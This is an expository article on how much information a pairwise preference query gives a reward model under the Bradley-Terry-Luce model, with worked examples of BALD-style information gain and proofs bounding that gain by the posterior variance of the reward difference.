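# How much a pairwise preference reveals about a reward model: information gain under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model and the posterior variance of rewards

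## What does a reward model learn from a pairwise comparison?

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's reply or a few seconds of a robot's movement, and returns a number for how good it is. Engineers build reward models from people's judgments when nobody can write down a formula for success. In each preference query, one annotator looks at a pair of items and picks the better one. After many queries, the engineers fit a function whose scores agree with the choices.

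Collecting answers takes time and money, and some queries are far more informative than others. Most reward models are based on the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, a statistical model of how people choose. It lets a learner (the program that fits the reward model and may also pick the queries) calculate how much information to expect from an answer before anyone gives it. That amount depends closely on how uncertain the learner still is about the difference between the two options' rewards.

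### Why people compare instead of scoring

Pairwise comparisons suit tasting experiments, where no natural measuring scale exists and the senses tire, even though a mark out of ten looks simpler to ask for. Ralph Bradley, one of the two statisticians the model is named after, came to paired comparisons through such experiments. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) argues that people judge tastes, odours and sounds more easily when they face only a few samples at a time.

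In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and the researchers found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also ran a version without people, fitting the reward model to either error-free comparisons or the true reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varies a lot. On Atari neither kind of label was consistently better, so the main argument for comparisons is that people find them easier to give.

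Picking the better of two replies is also far easier than writing a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives a real example in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One language model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that reply. The preference is recorded as a single binary label, without the reason for it, which might have been accuracy, the advice or length.

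The training data usually omits even the strength of the preference. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some early language-model projects let annotators grade their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the grade to a binary signal for training. Human preference data is still expensive, and Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000.

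### Where the reward model sits in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made reward models common. In the standard version, engineers first fine-tune a language model on replies that people wrote. Next they collect comparisons between the model's own replies and fit a reward model to them. Then they train the language model to produce replies with high predicted reward, with a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the fine-tuned version. Without the penalty, training tends to produce replies that score well because of the reward model's mistakes.

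The reward model is often a copy of the language model with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. In its simplest form, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the network extracts from the prompt and the reply. Liu and colleagues list 768 such features for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. Fitting the weights is then logistic regression, with the difference between the two replies' features as input.

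A reward model relies on features shared across replies because each reply is compared so rarely. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the Bradley-Terry formula. A public chatbot leaderboard had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling data set, each reply appears in only one comparison. That comparison can hardly determine the reply's score by itself, but it can shift the weights on features that thousands of other replies share, and so change predictions about unseen pairs.

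### The Bradley-Terry-Luce model

Ernst Zermelo first wrote the model down in 1928, for chess players. Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that a person chooses item a over item b is a's share of the two strengths:

P = strength(a) / (strength(a) + strength(b))

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived the same formula in 1959 from the axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects these derivations and many others. One starts from the requirement that odds multiply, so if people choose a over b at 2 to 1 and b over c at 3 to 1, they must choose a over c at 6 to 1.

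Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so the usual move is to write each strength as e^r, where r is the reward and may be any number. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(a) gives the form that the rest of the subject uses:

P = σ(Δ), where Δ = r(a) − r(b) and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Δ is the reward difference and P is the choice probability. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve. It is almost flat just above zero when b is much better, steepest at Δ = 0, where it equals one half, and almost flat again just below one when a is much better. The curve is symmetric, so a difference of −2 gives b the same advantage that +2 gives a.

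| Reward difference Δ | Odds in favour of a | Choice probability P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 |

Each extra unit of the reward difference Δ multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, but the probability rises by less and less as it approaches 1. Increasing Δ from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while increasing it from 2 to 4 adds only ten.

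Bradley reported that the model usually fits people's judgments well in food and consumer testing. In his worked example, which has 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, a standard test of fit found no evidence against the model. Judgments of long texts are a harder case. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists preferences that drift during labelling, depend on framing, or become circular when the choices get complex. If a person reliably prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, their answers violate the model's multiplication rule for odds, and no reward function can reproduce them.

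Christiano and colleagues allowed for annotator error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the choice probability at Δ = 4 from 0.98 to 0.93 and keeps it below 0.95 however large Δ is. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls the BTL model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", which seems about right.

### The likelihood of one answer

Fitting a reward model means looking for rewards that make the recorded answers probable. The log-likelihood of one answer is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it:

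ln σ(Δ) if the person chose a, and ln σ(−Δ) if the person chose b

Suppose the current reward model puts Δ at 2. If the person picks a, the log-likelihood is −0.13. If the person picks b, it is −2.13. Training adds up these numbers over all the answers and adjusts the network to raise the total. (Programmers flip the sign and minimise the result, the cross-entropy loss.)

The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward difference Δ measures how strongly one answer pushes Δ up or down. When the person picks a, the derivative is 1 − σ(Δ). If Δ is already 4, an answer for a gives a derivative of about 0.02, and an answer for b gives about −0.98. These values describe a single fitted model, though, and a surprising answer may only mean that the annotator was careless.

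### What the answers leave undetermined

A reward model learns only the differences between rewards from pairwise comparisons. Adding 5 to the reward of every reply to a prompt leaves every Δ and every choice probability for that prompt unchanged, so no number of comparisons between those replies could reveal the change. Nor can a comparison show whether both replies were good or both were bad, and Lambert points out that annotators often choose between two wrong answers. Christiano and colleagues dealt with the undetermined constant by shifting the predicted rewards to an average of zero.

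The constant is harmless in RLHF because it shifts the expected reward on that prompt equally for every version of the language model, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Comparing replies to different prompts would constrain the difference between the prompts' constants. Sun and colleagues studied such comparisons, but comparisons usually use two replies to the same prompt.

The scale of the rewards does show up in the answers, and it encodes how consistently annotators choose. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, every reply has a fixed quality, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the reply with the higher total. If the biases follow a particular bell-like distribution with spread s, the choice probability is σ(quality difference / s). Choices alone can't separate the quality difference from s, so the convention is to set s to 1 and let the rewards absorb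 it. For example, if two replies differ in quality by one unit and s = 0.5, the reward difference is 2 and 88% of annotators pick the better reply. With s = 2, the reward difference is 0.5 and only 62% do.

A large reward difference Δ means that people reliably choose one item, though that item may be only slightly better. A tiny flaw that every annotator notices can produce a larger Δ than a serious flaw that half of them miss.

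Pooling answers from people who disagree has the same effect as adding noise. Bradley retells an example in which two tasters compared pork roasts from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first taster chose the diet-1 roast in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. Fitting the model to each taster separately puts diet 2 ahead of diet 1 by Δ = 2.2 for the first taster and behind it by 0.6 for the second. Fitting it to the pooled answers puts diet 2 ahead by 0.5, a weak preference that neither taster had.

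The scale of the rewards also affects training, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point.

### From one reward function to a distribution over many

Maximising the likelihood produces a single reward function and doesn't show how many others would have fitted the answers nearly as well. A Bayesian treatment starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every candidate reward function before any answers come in, and updates it to a posterior, the distribution over reward functions given all the answers so far. Statisticians have done this with the Bradley-Terry model since at least Davidson and Solomon's *A Bayesian approach to paired comparison experimentation* (1973). Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a neural network, and the approximations have their own problems.

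The update follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability that the candidate gave to the observed answer, then rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose only two reward functions are possible, and the learner considers them equally likely. One gives shorter replies a higher reward, and the other does not depend on length. The query pairs a short reply with a long one that is otherwise just as good. Under the first function, the short reply's reward is higher by Δ = 2, so an annotator picks it with probability 0.88. Under the second, Δ = 0 and the probability is 0.50.

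If the annotator picks the short reply, the brevity function's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 and the indifferent function's becomes 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the probability of the brevity function rises from 0.50 to 0.64. If the annotator picks the long reply instead, the weights are 0.06 and 0.25, and the probability of the brevity function falls to 0.19.

If both reward functions put the first reply ahead by 2 in some other pair, they give the annotator's answer the same probability, so the posterior stays at one half each whichever reply the annotator picks. The same happens when both functions put Δ at 0, even though the answer is then as unpredictable as a coin toss. The first query was useful because the two functions gave its possible answers different probabilities.

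We can measure how useful a comparison is with two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p ln p, measures how uncertain it is. It is zero when one possibility has all the probability, and ln 2, or about 0.69, when two possibilities are equally likely. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a new distribution q from an old one p, Σ q ln(q/p), measures how much beliefs have changed, and is zero only if they haven't changed. Both quantities use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat, which equals 1.443 bits.

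In the toy case, the learner starts with 0.69 nats of entropy about the reward function. If the annotator picks the short reply, the entropy falls to 0.65 nats, and the divergence of the posterior from the prior is 0.04 nats. If the annotator picks the long reply, the entropy falls to 0.49 nats, and the divergence is 0.20 nats, five times as much. With a real reward model, the learner has to choose among thousands of candidate pairs before it knows any of the answers, so it needs to estimate how informative each answer is likely to be.

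## How much information does one answer carry?

Before asking, the learner can work out how much uncertainty each possible answer would leave, then average over the answers. Take the short reply and the long reply again. The learner expects the annotator to pick the short one with probability 0.69, which would leave 0.65 nats of entropy about the reward function, and the long one with probability 0.31, which would leave 0.49 nats. On average, 0.60 nats would remain. The learner starts with 0.69 nats, so it can expect the answer to remove about 0.09. This expected drop is the query's information gain:

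information gain = H(reward function) − average of H(reward function | answer)

H stands for entropy and the vertical bar means "given".

Lindley derived the measure from Claude Shannon's information theory in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He meant it for experiments done to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reports that the measure is still the most common objective in Bayesian experimental design, which chooses experiments by this kind of calculation.

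MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, used similar measures to choose training data. He pointed out that the calculation doesn't depend on how anyone will later test the model or on which mistakes are worst. It therefore applies widely, but it can favour data with little relevance to the predictions that matter, as Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues argue in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023). MacKay also warned that the calculation assumes one of the hypotheses is true, which he thought might be its main weakness. For a reward model, this means assuming that annotators choose according to the BTL model with one of the candidate reward functions.

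Information gain is an average over the possible answers and is never negative, but a single answer can leave the learner less certain than before. Suppose the learner already gives the brevity function a probability of 0.9, so the entropy is 0.33 nats. If the annotator then picks the long reply, the probability falls to 0.68 and the entropy rises to 0.63 nats. The learner considers that answer unlikely, though, and the average entropy over both answers still falls by 0.04 nats.

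### From reward functions to answers

The definition uses the entropy of a distribution over reward functions, which can be hard to compute. With Bayes' rule, we can calculate the same quantity using only entropies of the answer.

Write θ for the reward function and y for the answer. Entropy is an average of −ln p, so the gain is the average of

ln p(θ | y) − ln p(θ)

over every combination of reward function and answer, each weighted by its probability. Bayes' rule gives p(θ | y) / p(θ) = p(y | θ) / p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the answer averaged over all the reward functions. The gain is therefore also the average of

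ln p(y | θ) − ln p(y)

and this equals H(y) − average of H(y | θ). Information theorists call the quantity the mutual information between θ and y. It is symmetric, so the reward function carries exactly as much information about the answer as the answer carries about the reward function.

In a preference query, the answer has only two values. Each reward function gives a choice probability P, and the entropy of a yes/no answer with probability p is h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). If E[·] stands for an average over the posterior, the result is

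information gain = h(E[P]) − E[h(P)]

or, in words, the entropy of the average choice probability minus the average entropy of the choice probabilities.

The same quantity also measures disagreement. Fix one reward function, and average ln p(y | θ) − ln p(y) over the two answers. The result is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of that function's prediction from the average prediction:

P ln(P / E[P]) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P) / (1 − E[P]))

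Averaging this over the posterior again gives the information gain. A divergence is never negative, so the gain is zero only when all the reward functions that are still possible predict the same P. *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (2013) treats the hypotheses as a committee and uses the measure's statistical name, the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

Since P depends only on the reward difference Δ, the learner doesn't need to know anything else about the reward functions to calculate the gain. Even if the reward model is a neural network with a billion weights, an answer carries exactly as much information about those weights as it does about Δ.

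### A worked example

Suppose we know that two replies differ by one unit of reward but have no information about which is better. Then Δ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

The choice probability P is σ(1) = 0.731 in one case and σ(−1) = 0.269 in the other. Their average is 0.5, and h(0.5) = 0.693 nats. The entropy of the answer when Δ = +1 is

h(0.731) = −0.731 ln 0.731 − 0.269 ln 0.269 = 0.229 + 0.353 = 0.582 nats

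The entropy is also 0.582 nats when Δ = −1, because h(p) = h(1 − p). The information gain is 0.693 − 0.582 = 0.111 nats, or 0.16 bits.

The divergence calculation gives the same result, since each prediction diverges from the average by 0.731 ln(0.731/0.5) + 0.269 ln(0.269/0.5) = 0.278 − 0.167 = 0.111 nats. The original definition also gives 0.111 nats. If the annotator picks a, the probability that Δ = +1 rises from 0.5 to 0.731, and the learner's entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.582 nats. If the annotator picks b, the entropy falls by the same amount.

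This is little information for a question about exactly what the learner wants to know, because an annotator would pick the worse reply 27% of the time. A second annotator's answer about the same pair adds only 0.088 nats, since the first answer already provided part of that information. Gains calculated in sequence like this add up to the total information from all the answers.

### Estimating the gain from samples

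Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, built an algorithm on h(E[P]) − E[h(P)] and called it Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. They preferred this expression for computational reasons. With 10,000 candidate pairs, a learner using the original definition would have to make 20,000 trial updates to the posterior, one for each possible answer to each pair, and estimate the entropy after each update. The entropy of a posterior over thousands of parameters is usually impossible to compute exactly and hard to estimate from samples without bias. For models with infinitely many parameters, the entropy isn't well defined.

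To compute BALD, the learner needs only its current posterior and the entropies of a yes/no answer. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that the method works for any model with a posterior, whether or not it is a neural network.

In practice the learner draws M reward functions from the posterior and calculates the choice probability that each gives, P₁ to P_M. With P̄ for their plain average, the estimate is

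information gain ≈ h(P̄) − (1/M) × [h(P₁) + … + h(P_M)]

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, wrote out this estimate for the Bradley-Terry model. They took samples either from an ensemble of seven separately initialised networks or from 30 passes through a single network with dropout, which randomly switches off some units on each pass. Both methods only approximate true posterior samples. Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, had a model small enough to sample by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard simulation method. They used the same estimate to choose which pair of trade-offs to show a decision maker, such as a drug developer weighing efficacy against side effects.

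*Active learning with RESSPECT* (2020), a paper on allocating resources to astronomical observations, shows that the estimate equals the average divergence of each sampled prediction from P̄, so it can't be negative even with very few samples. But it tends to be too low. In the ±1 example with M = 2, both samples have the same Δ half the time, and the estimate is then zero. Otherwise it is 0.111 nats, so it averages 0.055, half the true value. With seven independent samples it averages 0.095. Rainforth and colleagues explain this kind of bias more generally, showing that applying a curved function to an unbiased estimate produces a biased one. When the sampled predictions lie close together, the estimate for every query averages roughly (M − 1)/M of the true value. This should do little harm to the ranking of queries, though random error in each estimate can still distort it.

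Shin and colleagues varied the size of the ensemble in one test with a simulated one-legged robot. The robot's final score was 1,089 with three networks, 1,092 with seven and 1,129 with fourteen. They ran each setting only three times, so the differences may well be noise.

A binary answer also makes a second layer of sampling unnecessary, because the learner can sum over the two possible answers. If annotators wrote a paragraph of feedback instead, the learner would have to sample possible paragraphs and estimate the average probability of each. Rainforth and colleagues report that, for most problems of that kind, the standard method needs at least eight times the computation to cut the mean squared error to a quarter.

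### The ceiling of one bit

The information gain is the entropy of the answer minus a nonnegative term. A yes/no answer has an entropy of at most ln 2 nats (0.693 nats, or one bit), so no preference query can yield more than that.

A query approaches the ceiling only when the average choice probability is close to one half and nearly every reward function in the posterior predicts one answer with near certainty. If Δ is +2 or −2 with equal probability, the gain is 0.47 bits; it rises to 0.87 bits at ±4 and 0.98 at ±6. At ±6, the posterior is split evenly between reward functions that predict opposite answers with near certainty, so the answer almost always shows which group is right.

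Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely reward functions takes about ten bits. Since an answer carries at most one bit, the learner needs at least ten answers, however it chooses its queries. If the answers yielded 0.16 bits each, as in the ±1 example, it would need more than 60.

Careless answers reduce the maximum information an answer can carry to 0.71 bits if annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. A learner that leaves carelessness out of its model will overestimate the information gain, especially for the queries that appear most decisive under that model.

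### Ignorance and noise

The entropy of the average prediction, h(E[P]), is called the predictive entropy and measures the learner's total uncertainty about the answer. It combines the learner's ignorance of the reward function, which more answers can reduce, with the annotator's own randomness, E[h(P)], which would remain even if the learner knew the reward function perfectly. Machine-learning researchers usually call these epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Information gain is the predictive entropy minus the annotator's randomness.

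Predictive entropy and information gain differ most when the learner knows that a pair is a tie. Every reward function the learner considers possible then gives Δ = 0 and P = 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 0.693 nats, the highest possible, and the information gain is zero. The table compares this case with several others. The listed values of Δ are equally likely in each case, and all quantities are in nats.

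| What the learner believes about Δ | Predictive entropy | Annotator's randomness | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for certain | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| +1 or −1 | 0.693 | 0.582 | 0.111 |
| +4 or −4 | 0.693 | 0.090 | 0.603 |
| +4 for certain | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |
| +2 or +4 | 0.250 | 0.228 | 0.022 |

Predictive entropy can't distinguish a tie from the most informative query in the table. In the last row, the two possible values of Δ are 2 apart, just as they are for +1 and −1, but the gain is only a fifth as large. Both values imply that the annotator will almost certainly pick a, so the answer hardly helps to tell them apart.

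*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that fetches plates and must learn how fast its user wants it to move. It starts with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Asking the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would split the possibilities in half if the user answered perfectly. But hardly anyone could tell the two movements apart, so the answer would be close to random whatever the user wanted. A choice between, say, 2 and 8 metres per second splits the range at the same point, and most users could answer it reliably.

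The researchers conclude that maximising information gain leads to easy questions without any extra term for easiness. This holds only for questions that are easy under each reward function the learner still considers plausible, but whose answers the learner can't predict. A question that everyone would answer the same way is also easy, but it yields almost no information.

What counts as randomness also depends on the model. A model that fits one reward function to everyone's answers treats disagreement between people as noise, but a model with a separate reward function for each person could treat much of that disagreement as differences in reward that it can learn.

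### Testing the method on preferences

Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD by modeling the reward function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which similar inputs tend to get similar values. They assumed that a person adds normally distributed noise to each item's reward before comparing, so the choice probability is Φ(Δ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which is S-shaped, much like σ. The derivation above works for either curve.

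If the reward function follows a Gaussian process, so does the difference between two rewards. Learning preferences therefore becomes a matter of classifying pairs, and the researchers could reuse their method for ordinary yes/no classification. They approximated the posterior of Δ by a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², which gives the gain in bits as

h(Φ(μ / √(s² + 1))) − (C / √(s² + C²)) × exp(−μ² / (2(s² + C²))), with C ≈ 1.04

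For a pair with μ = 0 and s = 1, the information gain is 0.28 bits. When s = 0, the reward difference is already known, so the gain is zero for any μ.

The formula uses a shortcut to calculate the average entropy. On a medical data set, queries chosen with this shortcut carried 0.2% less information than the best available query. Approximating the posterior lost far more information, about 7% with a method called expectation propagation and about 40% with the simpler Laplace approximation.

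For the preference experiments, Houlsby and colleagues converted the numerical values in three regression data sets into comparisons, so no people answered queries. BALD reached higher test accuracy than random selection for the same number of comparisons and was among the best of the methods they tried. On one data set it did badly over the first few queries, possibly because the researchers had fixed the settings of the Gaussian process in advance and the model overfitted. They suggest choosing the first few queries at random.

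Their classification tests also show when subtracting the noise matters. Ranking queries by predictive entropy alone worked poorly on an artificial data set with a block of noisy points along the boundary between the classes. On many of the real data sets it worked as well as BALD, which they took as a sign that those data contained little noise. People's preferences between chatbot replies are much less consistent, so ranking by predictive entropy alone is riskier there.

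## Why is the information at least a multiple of the posterior variance?

Since the information gain measures how much the plausible reward functions disagree about the answer, it should be related to the variance, the usual measure of spread, which is simpler to compute and reason about than an entropy. For a preference query, the two are closely tied. If the reward difference Δ is sure to lie between −B and B, then

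(κ/2) × Var(Δ) ≤ information gain ≤ (1/8) × Var(Δ)

where Var(Δ) is the variance of Δ over the posterior and κ is the smallest slope of the logistic function between −B and B. A weaker bound, with 2κ² in place of κ/2, is easier to prove. The proof goes from information to the variance of the choice probability P, and from there to the variance of Δ.

### From information to the variance of the choice

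By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of a probability p from a probability q for a yes/no answer is at least 2(p − q)².

For fixed q, the divergence minus 2(p − q)² is zero at p = q, and so is its derivative with respect to p. Its second derivative is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 4, which is never negative because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. The difference is therefore convex in p and never falls below zero, so the divergence is at least 2(p − q)².

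Now let p be the choice probability P under one reward function and q the average E[P], and average both sides over the posterior. The left side becomes the information gain and the right side becomes twice a variance:

information gain ≥ 2 Var(P)

In the earlier example with Δ = ±1, P is 0.231 above or below its average, so Var(P) is 0.053 and the lower bound is 0.107 nats. The exact gain is 0.111 nats.

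Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits*, prove the same inequality as their Lemma 7 without Pinsker. They start from h(E[P]) − E[h(P)] and compare the entropy curve h with its tangent line at E[P]. The second derivative of h is −1/(p(1 − p)), which is never above −4, so

h(P) ≤ h(E[P]) + (P − E[P]) × h′(E[P]) − 2(P − E[P])²

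The middle term averages to zero over the posterior, and the rest rearranges into the bound.

Two earlier papers used Pinsker's inequality: *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (Dong and Van Roy, 2018) and *On the Performance of Thompson Sampling on Logistic Bandits* (Dong, Ma and Van Roy, 2019). The 2019 proof swaps the two distributions in the divergence, so one line is wrong as an equality. The result still holds because the lower bound from Pinsker's inequality is the same in either order.

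The inequality holds for any model, not just BTL, in which the reward function determines the probability of the answer, so it also covers the normal curve Φ that Houlsby and colleagues used. Careless annotators only change the constant. If they answer at random 10% of the time, the probability of picking the first item becomes 0.05 + 0.9P, which has 0.81 times the variance of P, so the gain is at least 1.62 Var(P).

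The bound is tight when the choice probabilities are near one half and loose when they are near 0 or 1. For example, if Δ is +2 or +4 with equal probability, the bound 2 Var(P) is 0.005 nats, less than a quarter of the true information gain of 0.022 nats.

### A comparison as a logistic bandit

Gouverneur and colleagues studied logistic bandits rather than preferences. In a logistic bandit, an agent repeatedly picks an action, which is a list of numbers x, and receives a payoff of 1 with probability σ(β⟨x, θ⟩) and 0 otherwise. Here θ is an unknown list of weights, β is a known positive number, and ⟨x, θ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in x and θ. A typical use is recommending articles to a reader who clicks "like" or "dislike".

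A preference query has the same form if the reward is a weighted sum of features. Write φ(a) for the features of item a, so that r(a) = ⟨φ(a), θ⟩. Then

Δ = ⟨φ(a) − φ(b), θ⟩

and the "action" is the difference between the two feature vectors. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, call this difference the query vector.

Suppose the features are length in hundreds of words and number of factual errors. Reply a has features (1, 0) and reply b has (3, 1), so the query vector is (−2, −1). If annotators' weights are −0.5 for length and −2 for errors, Δ is 1 + 2 = 3, and they pick reply a over reply b 95% of the time.

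In the bandit papers, x and θ each have length at most 1, so β⟨x, θ⟩ is between −β and β. The difference between two feature vectors of length 1 can have length 2, so we halve the query vector and double β to apply the papers' results.

In Lemma 8, Gouverneur and colleagues apply the variance bound to an agent that uses Thompson sampling. This agent draws one θ from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that θ were true. According to the lemma, the action and its payoff together give at least 2 Var(P) nats of information about which action is best, with Var(P) averaged over the actions the agent might take.

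The proof assumes that each θ has its own best action, so learning the best action is the same as learning θ. The agent's random draw gives no new information about θ. All the information therefore comes from the payoff, and Lemma 7 gives the bound for each possible action.

A preference learner needs only Lemma 7, which applies to each query separately and doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum. The two problems also have different goals, because a bandit agent tries to get payoffs of 1, while someone fitting a reward model has no reason to favour pairs in which the annotator picks the first item.

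### From the choice to the reward difference

The slope of the logistic function is

σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = 1 / (2 + e^z + e^−z)

It equals 1/4 at z = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. Between −B and B, it is smallest at the two ends, which gives the minimum slope

κ = 1 / (2 + e^B + e^−B)

Two reward functions from the posterior give reward differences Δ and Δ*, and therefore choice probabilities P = σ(Δ) and P* = σ(Δ*). By the mean value theorem, P − P* equals (Δ − Δ*) times the slope of σ at some point between Δ and Δ*. That slope is at least κ, so (P − P*)² ≥ κ²(Δ − Δ*)².

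The variance of any quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws. Averaging over pairs of draws gives Var(P) ≥ κ² Var(Δ), and with the bound from Pinsker's inequality,

information gain ≥ 2κ² Var(Δ)

Both halves of this argument appear in the appendix of Dong and colleagues, stated for bandits.

| B | Minimum slope κ | Weaker constant 2κ² | Sharper constant κ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
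| 1 | 0.197 | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 0.0177 | 0.0006 | 0.0088 |

The minimum slope shrinks roughly like e^−B, so once B is large, each extra unit of B divides the slope by nearly three. The weaker constant shrinks by the square of that factor. At B = 4, a query whose Δ has a variance of 1 is guaranteed to yield only 0.0006 nats, which is too little to be useful.

B limits the difference between two rewards, so if every reward lies between −2 and 2, B is 4. B can also be specific to a query. If all plausible reward functions put two similar replies within one unit of each other, B = 1 is valid for that pair even if rewards elsewhere vary much more.

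### The sharper constant

The weaker bound combines two worst cases that can't happen together. The logistic function is flattest where P is close to 0 or 1, but Pinsker's factor of 2 is accurate only when P is close to one half, because near 0 or 1 even a small change in probability produces a large divergence.

The two effects partly cancel. If two reward functions give values of Δ that differ by a small amount d, their choice probabilities differ by about σ′ × d. The divergence between nearby probabilities is about half their squared difference divided by P(1 − P), which equals the slope σ′. This division cancels one of the two factors of σ′ in the squared difference, so the divergence is about ½ × σ′ × d².

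To make this exact for differences of any size, let ψ(x) = ln(1 + e^x). The log-likelihood of an answer is Δ − ψ(Δ) if the person picks a, and −ψ(Δ) if the person picks b. Now suppose the reward difference is x, but someone predicts the answer as if it were m. The divergence of the true distribution from the prediction is

ψ(m) − [ψ(x) + σ(x)(m − x)]

Since σ is the derivative of ψ, the square brackets contain the tangent line to ψ at x, evaluated at m. The divergence is therefore the height of the curve above this tangent at m, called a Bregman divergence. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025), which studies training data that gives only the share of positive labels in each group, derives this formula for the logistic function. The formula is one case of a general fact about exponential families (a large class of distributions that includes the normal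 and the Poisson), which *Regularized Rényi divergence minimization through Bregman proximal gradient algorithms* (2022) explains.

By Taylor's theorem, the height of the curve above the tangent is ½(m − x)² times the second derivative of ψ at some point between x and m. That second derivative is σ′, which lies between κ and 1/4 on the range, so

(κ/2)(m − x)² ≤ divergence ≤ (1/8)(m − x)²

For the lower bound on the gain, choose m so that σ(m) = E[P]. This m also lies between −B and B. The information gain is the average divergence from that prediction, so it is at least κ/2 times the average of (Δ − m)². The average squared distance from any point is at least the variance, which gives

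information gain ≥ (κ/2) Var(Δ)

For the upper bound, we instead predict the answer with σ(E[Δ]), the preference probability at the average reward difference. The average divergence from any fixed prediction q equals the information gain plus the divergence of E[P] from q, so it can't be smaller than the gain. By the Taylor bound, the average divergence from σ(E[Δ]) is at most (1/8) Var(Δ), so the gain is too.

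The next table compares all the bounds with the exact gain, in nats, for three cases. In each case, the two values of Δ are equally likely. B is 1 in the first row and 4 in the others.

| Δ | 2κ² Var(Δ) | (κ/2) Var(Δ) | 2 Var(P) | Exact gain | Var(Δ)/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 0.077 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.111 | 0.125 |
| +2 or +4 | 0.0006 | 0.0088 | 0.0051 | 0.022 | 0.125 |
| +4 or −4 | 0.010 | 0.141 | 0.465 | 0.603 | 2.000 |

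The sharper constant gives a larger lower bound than 2 Var(P) in the middle row, where the annotator will almost certainly pick a, and a smaller one in the other two rows. A learner that can compute both can use the larger one. In the last row the upper bound is useless because it exceeds the one-bit ceiling of 0.693 nats, as it does whenever Var(Δ) is more than about 5.5.

Going through probabilities also loosens upper bounds. *Highly Adaptive Ridge* (2024), a paper on a regression method, compares log-loss with squared distance in this way and gets a constant of 1/(32p²), where p is the smallest probability the model can give to an answer. At B = 2 this is 2.2, about 18 times larger than 1/8. Any finite constant was enough for that paper, so the looseness did no harm there.

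### Why the rewards have to be bounded

A large variance in Δ doesn't guarantee an informative answer. If Δ is equally likely to be −1 or +1, its variance is 1 and the gain is 0.111 nats. Moving the two values to 2 and 4 leaves the variance at 1 but cuts the gain to 0.022 nats. The gain falls to 0.0012 nats at 5 and 7, and to 0.00002 nats at 9 and 11, where the annotator picks a more than 99.98% of the time whichever value is right.

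The guarantee can also fail when Δ is centred on zero. Let Δ be +M or −M with equal probability. The variance is M², which grows without limit as M increases, but the gain always stays below 0.693 nats. At M = 10, the gain is less than 0.007 nats per unit of variance, and this ratio approaches zero as M grows. So no single positive constant works for every posterior.

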